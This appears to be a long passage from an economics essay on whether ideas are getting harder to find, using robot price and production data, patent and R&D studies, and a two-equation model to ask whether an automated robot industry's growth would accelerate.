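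Output per hour, which also depends on the amount of equipment per worker, has stagnated too. The Productivity Institute's *Q4 2023 uninterrupted US productivity growth continues* estimates that it fell by 6% in American manufacturing after 2011, leaving a gap of 36.6% to the earlier trend. TFP accounts for about 60% of that gap and slower investment for about a third. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour fell in 54 of 80 manufacturing industries between 2019 and 2025.

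### Measuring progress in robots

Calculating β for robots would require a *quality-adjusted price series*, which tracks the cost of a given amount of robot work from year to year. List prices alone are not enough, because a new robot arm may cost the same as the old one but lift twice the load, place parts more precisely or break down half as often. The series would have to account for payload, precision, speed and reliability, each weighted by how much it matters for the job.

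Such a price is a reasonable stand-in for the technology level A. If robots that do the same work take half as much labour, material and equipment to build, an automated factory could make twice as many with the same resources.

Bloom and colleagues did not estimate β for robots, and Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data even on how robot prices fall as production grows. They cite a figure from the investment firm ARK Invest, but note that ARK does not provide the raw data. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, which would mean that A grows by 17% to 69% a year.

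Epoch AI reports that Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with basic models at about $1,600. These are different products from different companies, so the price gap does not establish a tenfold improvement in technology. A basic model may carry less, break sooner or do fewer things than the expensive one. A single comparison between suppliers also cannot show how fast the technology improves each year.

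Spending on robot research is also hard to measure. NCSES assigns a company's R&D to its main line of business, so a carmaker's work on robots may count as research on cars. Robots also improve through the work of companies that don't make them, such as motor and gearbox makers and AI companies that write control software. Patents or published papers could help divide each company's R&D spending by subject, as they did for chip companies, but they would not show how much any robot had improved.

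### A sample calculation of β

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the quality-adjusted price of a robot falls 5% a year and research effort grows 10% a year. A then grows about 5% a year. Because this rate stays constant while research effort grows, research productivity falls 10% a year, and β is 10 ÷ 5, or 2.

After fourteen years, robots cost half as much for the same work and the industry employs four times as many researchers, so the returns to research are 0.5.

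Several other things can lower the price of a robot without any improvement in its design:

- Larger production runs spread the cost of tools and factories over more robots. Epoch AI notes that humanoid makers have so far invested little in highly automated production lines because demand has not required it, so growing sales alone could bring large savings.
- Companies can move production to places with lower wages. An industry without human workers would gain nothing from this.
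- Competition can reduce profit margins. Chinese makers of robot gearboxes, for example, accept lower margins than their established Japanese rivals.

Each of these makes A seem to grow faster than it did, and β come out too low.

Control software has the opposite effect. A warehouse robot that sorts twice as many parcels after a software update has become twice as useful, but the price of its hardware does not change. Epoch AI gives the example of Physical Intelligence, whose software performs high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A price series that ignores such gains understates the growth of A and overstates β. Counting the gains but not the research behind them would understate β.

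The corrections could be large enough to change the conclusion, as these invented figures show.

| Assumption | Growth of A | Growth of research effort | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot prices at face value | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Scale, wages and margins explain 2 points of the price fall | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Software adds 5 points that prices miss | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Both corrections | 8% | 10% | 1.25 |
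| Both, with software research counted too | 8% | 15% | 1.9 |

If research effort grows 10% a year, Davidson and Hadshar's guess about robot technology implies a β of between 0.14 and 0.6. That would be much closer to the β for chips, about 0.2, than to the β for the whole economy, which is above 3. Both the guess and the 10% growth rate are assumptions, so this calculation mainly shows the need for better price data.

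### How fast robot production is growing

There are far better data on how many robots factories make. An April 2026 study by Epoch AI estimates 2025 production and the recent doubling time for five types of robot.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
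| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

These rates measure growth in production, not in technology. A company that builds a second factory identical to its first doubles its production while A stays the same. Robotic arms could improve quickly even though sales grow slowly in a mature market. Most humanoids still go to researchers or serve as marketing, and Epoch AI considers the six-month figure for them unreliable because it starts from a small number.

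The study estimates how much faster production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. In comparable cases from the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. For instance, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. A similar shock would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to five to eight months, and for more established types to ten to sixteen months.

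Building new factories would be the first obstacle. Epoch AI expects a factory with ample funding to take six to nine months to build in China, where ten to twelve months is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting existing car plants, which takes six to ten months.

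These delays also slow the growth of self-reproducing industry. Suppose A is 0.7, so the stock of machines would double in about a year if new machines started work at once. If each addition takes nine months to build, the doubling time is about 17 months. If it takes two years, the doubling time is about two years. In the nine-month case, doubling A shortens the doubling time only to about 11 months, because better robots do not help until the factory is finished. Halving the doubling time would also require faster construction.

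Components are the other obstacle. The scarcest are reducers, the joint gearboxes that currently limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. In the design that Epoch AI uses for its calculations, six are planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as those in the thighs. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. The supply of another type, used in elbows, sets the same limit. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short next, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

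Reducers need precise machining but not the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Epoch AI thinks strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Better software for simple grippers would make many of those parts unnecessary, which is one way research could raise A without improving the parts themselves.

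Epoch AI's estimate of factory space is less reliable. Epoch AI calculates that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, based on the planned output of a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It cuts the company's target by 40%, but the output it assumes is still at least twelve times what the plant currently produces.

Epoch AI considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable if the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Production would have to double every nine to twelve months to grow from the 200,000 a year it expects in 2027 to the lower range, and every six to eight months to reach the higher one.

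Those figures resemble the one-year doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar propose for fully automated industry, but Epoch AI assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It leaves out robots building robots, which it expects to speed up production only after the first few waves. A small robot industry can also double quickly because, unlike a self-reproducing one, it can buy steel, electricity and machine tools from an economy that grows much more slowly.

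## Whether ideas or their economic payoff have become scarcer

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from its effects, such as higher productivity or bigger harvests. This could miss ideas that go unused, as an example in the magazine Asterisk illustrates. Suppose plant breeders develop better seeds as quickly as ever, but farmers haven't heard of the seeds or think them too risky to plant. Harvests would stagnate and measured research productivity would fall, although the breeders were no less productive.

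The difference matters for automated industry because AI researchers could greatly increase the supply of robot and factory designs, but A rises only when factories use them.

### Patents and company growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to separate invention from its payoff. It first estimates how many patents companies get from their research, then how much faster they grow when they patent more. The data cover nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, but the patent counts stop at applications filed in 2016 because the patent office had not yet decided on many later ones.

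R&D spending in these data rose 2.9-fold after inflation, while the growth rate of sales per worker stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues found the same divergence. Yet patents per dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Patents per dollar fell among listed companies, but these companies' share of patents also fell, from 63% to 55%. Adjusting R&D for skilled wages instead of consumer prices would probably make the overall increase in patents per dollar larger, because wages have risen faster.

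To check whether the additional patents were trivial, Fort and colleagues also count citations by other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to R&D. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then dropped sharply, but ended above their starting level.

These averages could rise simply because the most inventive companies came to do a larger share of the research, so Fort and colleagues also compare each company with itself over time. They estimate an *elasticity*, the percentage increase in patents that goes with a 1% increase in a company's accumulated research. Because many companies do not report R&D, they repeat the estimate with three payroll measures.

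| Measure of research | Elasticity, 1977–81 | Elasticity, 2012–16 | Yearly company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | 0.27 | 0.51 | 68,000 |
| Payroll of research laboratories | 0.09 | 0.20 | 96,500 |
| Payroll of professional and management sites | 0.26 | 0.39 | 430,000 |
| Total payroll | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.8 million |

By the first measure, 10% more research was associated with 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.9% more in the 2010s. (The paper's main text gives the later elasticity as 0.48 rather than 0.51.) These elasticities resemble the parallel-work exponent λ, but λ applies to a whole field rather than a single company expanding.

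Companies in general might still have been getting fewer patents from a given amount of research. Fort and colleagues test this with 18 combinations of patent and research measures and find a clear decline in only two. One of these is the most direct comparison, between ordinary patents and R&D spending, where patents grew much more slowly than companies' R&D alone would predict. Fort and colleagues accept this as some support for the view that patents are getting harder to obtain.

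They then measure the economic payoff using 321,000 records of companies' growth over five-year periods. In 1977–82, companies whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster also increased their sales per worker 1.2 points faster. The difference was 3.7 points in 2012–17, but it had already been 4.7 points in 1982–87, so the link looks fairly steady rather than increasingly strong.

Finally, they divide the total sales growth of patenting companies into the parts that patents and employment predict and a remainder.

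| Five-year period | Sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5% | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27% | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The last three columns are in percentage points and may not add up exactly because of rounding. The figure for 1987–92 is too high because the sales data include financial companies only from 1992 on.

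Patents predict 1 to 4 points of growth in every period, or about a quarter of the total over forty years. The growth that patents do not predict turned negative after 2007, so Fort and colleagues conclude that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find. They cannot say what caused the change. Two possible causes are that companies now benefit less from each other's discoveries and that American companies increasingly make their products abroad, where these data do not count their sales.

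The patent column, however, fits poorly with Fort and colleagues' conclusion. R&D nearly tripled, but the growth that patents predict did not increase. They point out that more research can produce more patents each year without raising the percentage growth rate of the patent stock.

### What patents leave out

Patents differ in how much technical improvement they represent, but a patent on a much better gearbox counts the same as one on a slightly different bracket. Companies may also patent more of their inventions because the law has changed or because they want protection against lawsuits. Patents per dollar would then rise even if companies invented no more than before.

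Fort and colleagues reasonably reply that a flood of trivial patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth. But a steady link between patents and company growth does not establish that the average patent still contains as much technical progress. A patent can help its owner grow by keeping competitors out of the market, whatever its technical merit, and growth at one company may come at another's expense.

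They also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more and be getting harder to find. This is a particular problem for production methods, because a better way of running an assembly line is easier to keep secret than a new product, which a competitor can buy and take apart.

The results also provide less evidence about machinery than their scale suggests. Manufacturers held 78% of the patents in the late 1970s but only 30% in the 2010s, and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%. Some of this shift comes from classification, because a company that designs goods and pays others to make them may count as a wholesaler or a service company. But much of the recent growth in patents came from computing and telecommunications.

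Fort and colleagues thank Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones, two of the economists who reported the original finding, for comments on the paper, but this does not mean that Bloom and Jones agree with it.

### Higher returns that do not last

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, link companies' R&D to the productivity of their individual factories without using patents. They use more than 670,000 yearly factory records from American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They estimate each factory's total factor productivity (TFP), then test how strongly it varies with the owner's R&D a year earlier, comparing factories within the same narrow industry.

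The elasticity of TFP to R&D was 0.010 until 1999, 0.013 in the following decade and 0.019 from 2008 to 2018. Doubling a company's R&D therefore went with about 0.7% higher TFP in the first period and 1.3% in the last. Companies might do more research because they already expect to become more productive, so Ando and colleagues repeat the test using only the variation in R&D that tax credits predict. The elasticity again rises from 0.010 to 0.019. When they compare each factory only with itself, it rises from almost zero to 0.010.

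They also estimate how much yearly revenue an extra dollar of accumulated research brings in. This return rose from 8.8% to 23.5% if research loses 15% of its commercial value each year, and from 16.0% to 48.3% if it loses 30%. The effect of R&D on TFP does not differ significantly between the three broad branches of manufacturing, one of which includes machinery.

Such high returns are puzzling because companies should keep adding research until the last dollar earns no more than it costs. Ando and colleagues look for a rising cost that could explain why companies don't do more research. But interest rates fell, tax treatment became more generous, and the pay of scientists and engineers fell by about 5% relative to that of other workers. By elimination, they conclude that research must be losing its value faster, as rivals replace each other's products more quickly. A separate estimate,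 based on how companies' R&D varies with that of their competitors, also shows faster obsolescence.

The elimination argument depends on a complete list of candidates, but it offers a way to reconcile productive laboratories with slow growth. In the 1980s, Lotus 1-2-3 took the market from VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program. Lotus earned a lot from its research, but part of its revenue came from sales VisiCalc lost, and users gained only the difference between the two programs. Ando and colleagues measure output by revenue, which does not separate the value of product improvements from sales taken from competitors. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), they accept that, because of obsolescence, more R&D does not necessarily make the whole economy's productivity grow faster.

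They also argue that if research productivity were falling 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their R&D budgets. But a company can reasonably pay more for each improvement if it can sell that improvement to a larger market, as chipmakers did.

### Adoption and competition

A country's productivity depends on how productive each company is and how much each one produces. Suppose one robot maker builds 100 robots per worker and another builds 50, with half the industry's workers at each. The average is 75. If the more productive company grows to employ 70% of the workers, the average rises to 85 without any new inventions. If the less productive company grows instead, the average can fall even if the research is good.

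According to Asterisk, this kind of reallocation has worked less well in the United States. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average company's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates mainly blame a slowdown in how quickly lagging companies catch up with leaders. Neither result establishes the underlying cause, which might be market power, regulation or poor access to finance.

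Adoption problems probably explain some of the measured decline in research productivity, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it. Measured research productivity in the United States has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, so each idea would now have to add only about a fortieth as much to TFP growth as it did then.

### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Another objection is to defining research productivity by percentage growth. The economist Brad DeLong agrees that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure, but asks in *Should-Read* (2017) why it should be the benchmark. The Nintil essay similarly notes that some technologies improve by steady amounts for a time, and others faster than exponentially. It also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that one should by default expect steady progress from exponentially growing inputs.

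A hypothetical robot industry illustrates why the definition matters. Its A starts at 0.7, and a research team of fixed size raises it by 0.07 every year.

| Year | New robots per robot per year (A) | Improvement that year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 10% | 12 months |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5% | 6 months |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.3% | 4 months |
| 30 | 2.8 | 2.5% | 3 months |

As with the toolmaker's machines at a β of 1, the absolute gains stay constant while research productivity falls, here by three-quarters, and both measures are valid.

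For doubling times, though, the percentage gain in A is more useful than the absolute gain. Halving the doubling time always requires doubling A, so the same absolute gain shortens it by less as A rises. The first decade of research takes six months off the doubling time, the second takes off two, the third takes off one, and each later decade takes off a smaller amount.

Absolute gains also depend on the choice of units. If the labour needed to build a robot falls from 100 hours to 50 and then to 25, the savings shrink from 50 hours to 25. But output per thousand hours rises from 10 robots to 20 and then to 40, so the gains grow from 10 robots to 20. Productivity doubles twice by either measure.

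The same arithmetic helps reconcile the patent results with those of Bloom and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 researchers add 50 designs a year to a stock of 1,000. Later, 2,000 researchers add 150 a year to a stock of 2,000. Each researcher now produces 50% more designs. The stock grows 7.5% a year instead of 5%, but the number of researchers has doubled, so research productivity, measured as the growth rate per researcher, has fallen by a quarter.

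If λ is 1 and A is the stock of ideas, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as A grows if β is below 1. An increase in patents per researcher is therefore evidence against a β above 1 for the stock of patents, but is consistent with a β of 0.5, for example.

The economy-wide β of just above 3 need not conflict with this, because it refers to TFP. If the stock of ideas had to grow 3% to raise TFP by 1%, a β of 3 for TFP would correspond to a β of 1 for ideas. Fort and colleagues find that the growth rate of the total stock of patents has risen in recent decades, with large swings. But research productivity would have stayed constant only if that rate had risen in proportion to research effort.

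β captures the net effect of harder problems and better tools, so a high β also does not mean that researchers have become less capable. The Nintil essay contrasts the particle accelerators at CERN with Marie and Pierre Curie's laboratory. Today's experiments are far more complex, but physicists also have computers and better materials to build them with. According to the essay, there is no obvious reason why harder problems should always outweigh better tools.

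### Measures that avoid the dispute

Chip density is the cleanest evidence, because one can count transistors without knowing who patented what or which company gained customers. But the estimate depends on which companies' research one includes, so Nintil recalculated it for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the suppliers of chipmaking equipment, leaving out companies that mainly design chips. Research effort at the included companies rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. If density kept doubling every two years, that implies a β of about 0.3, slightly higher than the 0.2 in Bloom and colleagues' main estimate.

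Crop yields avoid the problems with patents and market share, but only partly avoid the adoption problem, since a harvest depends on which seeds farmers plant. Yields from field trials, in which researchers plant the newest varieties themselves, would measure invention better. For robots, the equivalent would be tests of the best machines available at a given cost, alongside a survey of what factories use.

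The dispute affects the company and TFP figures most. If markets caused part of the slowdown, the economy-wide β overstates how fast technology itself gets harder to improve, but the β for chips would not change.

### What each explanation implies for robots

If invention is the scarce step, more AI researchers would help directly, though less and less as A rises. With λ and β both at 1, ten times as many researchers would at first raise A's percentage growth rate tenfold. Once A was ten times higher, that rate would have fallen back to what the original team achieved at the start.

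AI systems that do research might also avoid one cause of the measured decline. Fort and colleagues cite a model by Ekerdt and Wu in which average research productivity falls for a while because expanding laboratories hire people less suited to research. Copies of an AI system would all be equally suited to it.

If a lack of adoption or competition limits the economic payoff from ideas, more researchers would help less. The Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute where Goldschlag works, argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that millions of AI scientists might not produce a productivity boom, because their ideas would still have to spread through the economy. It suggests slow diffusion between companies, an ageing population and regulation as possible obstacles.

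An automated industry that adopts its own designs might avoid some of these obstacles. Its growth alone would bring new designs into use quickly. If the stock of robots doubles every year and few wear out, half of all robots are less than a year old. A new design could therefore reach half the stock within a year without anyone upgrading an old machine, and software could spread even faster.

Better factories would also tend to displace worse ones. Suppose a fifth of all robots are of a new design with an A of 1.4, the rest have an A of 0.7, and each type builds only more of its own kind. The new design makes up a third of all robots after one year, half after two, and two-thirds after three. Companies today often fail to expand in line with their productivity, but here the more productive design would gain share because it reproduces faster.

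That depends on factories being free to reinvest what they make. A company with the best design might refuse to license it, and its competitors might hold the land, permits or gearboxes it needs to expand. Rival companies might also spend much of their AI research on overtaking each other with similar products, as Ando and colleagues suggest human researchers increasingly do.

Even an industry with a single owner would not adopt every improvement. A new robot arm may need new moulds and machine tools, and if a better design arrives every few months, replacing the tooling each time could lose more output than the new designs add. The owner would do better skipping some versions, so A would rise in steps and lag behind the best available design.

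## What happens to doubling times when machines supply the researchers

The sceptical case against an industrial explosion consists of two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each further percentage improvement in machines takes more research than the last.
2. An industry of robots that build robots can speed up only if its machines keep improving.
3. Therefore the growth of such an industry will slow down.

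The first premise holds for most of the technologies economists have measured. The second holds as long as twice as many machines can build no more than twice as many new ones. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because neither premise specifies how much research the industry does, and an industry that stops improving its designs can still use the old ones.

### Two equations

A small model makes it possible to check which outcome follows from which assumptions. Its first equation gives the number of machines that the industry adds each year:

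new machines per year = s × A × K^γ

K is the stock of robots and other productive machines, and A is the technology level. The share of the machines' work that goes into building more machines instead of goods for people is s, which the model holds constant. The exponent γ (gamma) is the *returns to machines*, which measures how the output of new machines changes with the stock when technology is fixed. Doubling the stock doubles that output if γ is 1, but raises it by only about 50% if γ is 0.6, because something else the machines need, such as land or ore, has not doubled.

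The second equation is the idea production function:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × S^λ

The doubling times below are calculated from these two equations, not taken from published forecasts. Unless stated otherwise, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. The model leaves out wear, construction delays and any ceiling on A.

### If research effort stays fixed

Suppose first that the industry never expands its research and that γ is 1. Improvements come more and more slowly, but A never falls. In the long run, A rises in proportion to time^(1/β), so doubling times keep shortening by ever smaller amounts.

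For example, suppose A initially improves by 5% a year and β is 3.1, roughly the value for the American economy. After ten years, A is 35% higher and the doubling time has fallen from twelve months to just under nine. The industry has doubled about twelve times, compared with ten if technology had stayed fixed. A takes 49 years to double and about 420 more to double again. At the chip industry's β of 0.2, the first doubling of A takes 15 years and the second takes 17.

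With a β of 3.1, the doubling time would look nearly constant. This is the most favourable case for the sceptic as long as γ is 1, and even here growth does not slow.

### If research effort grows with the machines

AI researchers run on computers, which are part of the machine stock, K. If the industry devotes a fixed share of its machines to research, research effort, S, grows in proportion to K, so it doubles each time the industry does.

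Dividing the second equation by the first shows how much A improves for each percentage increase in K. With γ at 1:

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of K = constant × K^λ ÷ A^(1+β)

When K^λ grows faster than A^(1+β), the ratio of K^λ to A^(1+β) rises and A's growth speeds up; when K^λ grows more slowly, the ratio falls and A's growth slows. Over time the two therefore grow at the same rate, so A is proportional to K^(λ/(1+β)). The exponent is positive for any finite β, so each doubling of the machine stock shortens the next one.

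| | β | Change in doubling time with each doubling | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed technology | – | none | 12 months | 10 years |
| As in corn (version 1) | 7.2 | −8% | 5.6 months | 7.0 years |
| As in the US economy | 3.1 | −16% | 2.6 months | 5.2 years |
| As in chips | 0.2 | −44% | 2 days | 2.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply the stock about a thousandfold. Even if machines were as hard to improve as corn, the industry would reach that point three years sooner than at fixed technology. The difficulty of research still matters a great deal, since ten doublings take three times as long with corn's β as with that of chips. (A two-day doubling is a reason to distrust the model at that point, not a prediction.)

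The 5.2-year figure also assumes that A rises by 18% during the first doubling, which is fast for machinery. If A improves at only 5% a year at first, ten doublings take about six years. A lower λ also lengthens the total. With the same returns to research, it is 5.8 years if λ is 0.5, as it might be when a research workforce expands very suddenly.

### How many doublings until growth is twice as fast

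Davidson and Hadshar address the same question with a table of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The table gives 3 for the aggregate economy, 2 to 10 for agriculture, and 0.2 for Moore's law, all from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β. Other rows, drawn from studies of how costs fall as an industry gains experience, give 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy, and 2 to 5 for a group of mostly electrical industries. Because halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which robots can multiply, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot population will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

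Using β in this way slightly overstates the acceleration. If research effort grows in proportion to the machine stock, the number of stock doublings needed for each doubling of A is (1+β)/λ. The improvement made during one doubling of the stock depends on how fast A is improving and how long the doubling takes. Once A has doubled, research is 2^β times harder and the stock doubles in half the time. With λ at 1, achieving the same improvement per stock doubling therefore takes 2^(1+β) times as many researchers, which requires 1+β doublings of the stock.

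| | Doublings needed, reading β directly | Doublings needed, if research grows with the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 4 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 3–11 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The extra doubling hardly matters for agriculture, but it changes the chip figure sixfold. Without this correction, a β of 0.2 means that doubling the robot population raises A 32-fold and cuts the doubling time from a year to 11 days. With it, A rises by 78% and the doubling time falls to just under seven months.

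Davidson and Hadshar's reading would be right under the stronger assumption that the AI researchers running on each computer become more productive at the same rate as robots become easier to build. Research effort would then grow in proportion to A × K instead of K alone. With λ at 1, the number of doublings needed would be exactly β, and ten doublings at a β of 3.1 would take 4.5 years. The assumption is plausible because AI has recently improved faster than robots.

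For the rows based on experience, the extra doubling disappears if an industry learns to build robots more cheaply just by building them, because progress then depends on how many it has built and not on how long that took. But the industries in the studies behind those rows were also doing research while their production grew, usually over many years. A robot industry that doubled every few months would have less time for research per doubling, so its costs would probably fall less than the historical curves suggest. Adding one doubling to the whole range of one to five gives two to six, and ten doublings would then take 3.3 to 6.3 years instead of 2.0 to 5.8.

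### If twice the machines make less than twice as many

When γ is below 1, growth in the stock works against itself. Each doubling of K reduces the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1−γ) unless A rises enough to compensate. Whether it rises enough depends on the returns to research, r (or λ/β). Doubling times shorten only if:

r > 1 − γ, or equivalently r + γ > 1

Doubling times stay constant if the two sides are equal and lengthen if r is smaller. The table shows how much each doubling time differs from the last.

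| β | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −44% | −43% | −41% |
| 3.1 | −16% | −6% | +4% |
| 7.2 | −8% | +4% | +17% |

At a β of 3.1 and a γ of 0.6, ten doublings take about twelve years, and the tenth takes 17 months. The sceptic's conclusion is correct here, but it needs a third premise, that the returns to machines diminish. Whether improvements can make up for those diminishing returns then depends on how much harder research gets.

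There is no direct estimate of γ for an automated industry, but cost shares give a rough guide. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of it, a standard result that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses for a different purpose. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that labour makes up half the cost of producing capital, which would put γ today at about 0.5 if the human workforce did not grow. At the economy-wide β, doubling times would shorten only once machines and the things they make accounted for more than 68% of costs (γ above 0.68).

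Full automation would remove the human share of inputs, but production would still need land, ores and sunlight. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) takes γ to be about 1, on the grounds that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots. Like Davidson and Hadshar, it predicts that innovation will make up for scarce resources. That may be right, but such innovation is part of what raises A, so counting it in both γ and r would make acceleration look more likely than it is.

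Cost shares also change. If ore is hard to replace and its supply doesn't grow, its share of each robot's cost rises as everything else gets cheaper. γ would then fall as the industry grew, and doubling times that had been shortening could begin to lengthen.

Human history is one long example of growth with a fixed input. According to Forethought, the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Farmland did not double each time, so better methods must have more than made up for the limited land. Forethought attributes this to larger populations producing more ideas as well as more food. This history shows that acceleration is possible when γ is below 1, but medieval farmers' returns to research are unknown, and other things changed over two thousand years. The acceleration ended when people began to have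 fewer children, a change these equations do not include.

### The knife-edge objection

Economists call a result a *knife edge* if it depends on a number having exactly the right value. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that two earlier reports on AI and economic growth, one by Tom Davidson and the other by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, rely on knife-edge results. Both reports define explosive growth as world output growing 30% a year, about ten times the historical rate.

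The essay traces their conclusions to the AK model, in which output is proportional to the stock of capital. Growth eventually fades if output responds even slightly less than proportionally to capital, and output becomes infinite in finite time if it responds slightly more than proportionally. The essay calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of this sensitivity once AI can replace all human labour, because every remaining input can then be accumulated.

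This is a fair description of the two-equation model without research. If A is constant, doubling times lengthen when γ is below 1 and shorten when it is above 1. The essay reports Erdil and Besiroglu's reply that research moves this boundary. Using Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.32 for the returns to research, they find that growth still accelerates with a capital exponent as low as 0.68. This matches the condition above, since 0.68 and 0.32 add up to 1. Any value of γ between 0.68 and 1 is enough, so the result does not depend on one exact value.

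Which side of the boundary an industry falls on also makes little difference at first. At a β of 3.1, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold expansion) take 9.5 years if γ is 0.70, where growth accelerates, and 10.7 years if γ is 0.65, where it slows. The difference becomes enormous only if the same exponents hold for many more doublings.

In response to Erdil and Besiroglu, the essay predicts that r would drift from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it did, doubling times would stop shortening at a γ of 1 and would lengthen at a γ below 1.

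As an economy grows, research spreads over more products, so gains within each one need not add up to accelerating growth overall. A pizzeria might become more productive the more pizza it makes, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and better pizza ovens don't help with those. This is a good reason not to apply the chip industry's β to a whole network of factories. It is a weaker objection to using the economy-wide β of about 3, because that estimate comes from an economy that was already adding new products.

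The essay also argues that there must be demand for the output. If owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty new cities. In the model, this would appear as a fall in s. Halving s doubles the doubling time, which cancels the benefit of one doubling of A. At a β of 3.1, that is the benefit of four doublings of the machine stock.

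The essay cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity has historically grown by steady amounts instead of steady percentages. In an ordinary economy with a limited workforce, the growth rate of income per person would then gradually fall. In a robot industry with a γ of 1, A determines the growth rate, so steady gains in A would still shorten doubling times.

The essay predicts that AI will produce a faster but temporary rise in growth, and describes sustained growth of 30% a year as hard to imagine. But growth of 30% a year means doubling about every two and a half years, and an automated industry that doubled every year would exceed that without any improvement in technology. The whole economy would grow that fast only once the industry made up most of it. How fast such an industry grows at first is a separate question from whether its growth accelerates.

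### Feedback between technologies

The two-equation model has only one kind of technology, but robots depend on several. Better chips make AI researchers cheaper to run, those researchers can design better robots, and the robots can build chip factories at lower cost. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as an *innovation network*, in which ideas still get harder to find, but research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

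They find that automating research strengthens both technological feedback between sectors and economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of research.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how to test this condition. One draws up a table with a row and a column for everything that accumulates. Each entry shows how much faster the item in the row accumulates, in percent, when the item in the column is 1% larger. The table's *dominant eigenvalue* summarises the strength of all the feedback together, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. For the two-equation model, with research effort proportional to K, the table is:

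| | Effect of 1% more machines | Effect of 1% better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Machines added per year | γ% | 1% |
| Yearly increase in A | λ% | (1−β)% |

At a β of 3.1, the eigenvalue is about 1.30 if γ is 1, 1.11 if γ is 0.8, and 0.93 if γ is 0.6. This test always gives the same result as the condition that r + γ must exceed 1. With a γ of 0.8, neither more machines alone nor better technology with fixed research effort would produce acceleration, but the two together would.

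Progress in another sector can strengthen the feedback further. Suppose separate advances in chips and software double the productivity of AI researchers each time the machine stock doubles. Research effort then quadruples with every doubling of the stock. At a β of 3.1 and a γ of 1, A doubles after about two doublings of the stock instead of four, and ten doublings take 3.4 years instead of 5.2. Even if robots are as hard to improve as the average American product, they could still benefit from easier progress in chips and software.

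Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model's output goes to infinity within six years, which is called a *singularity*. This result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as automation advances fast enough.

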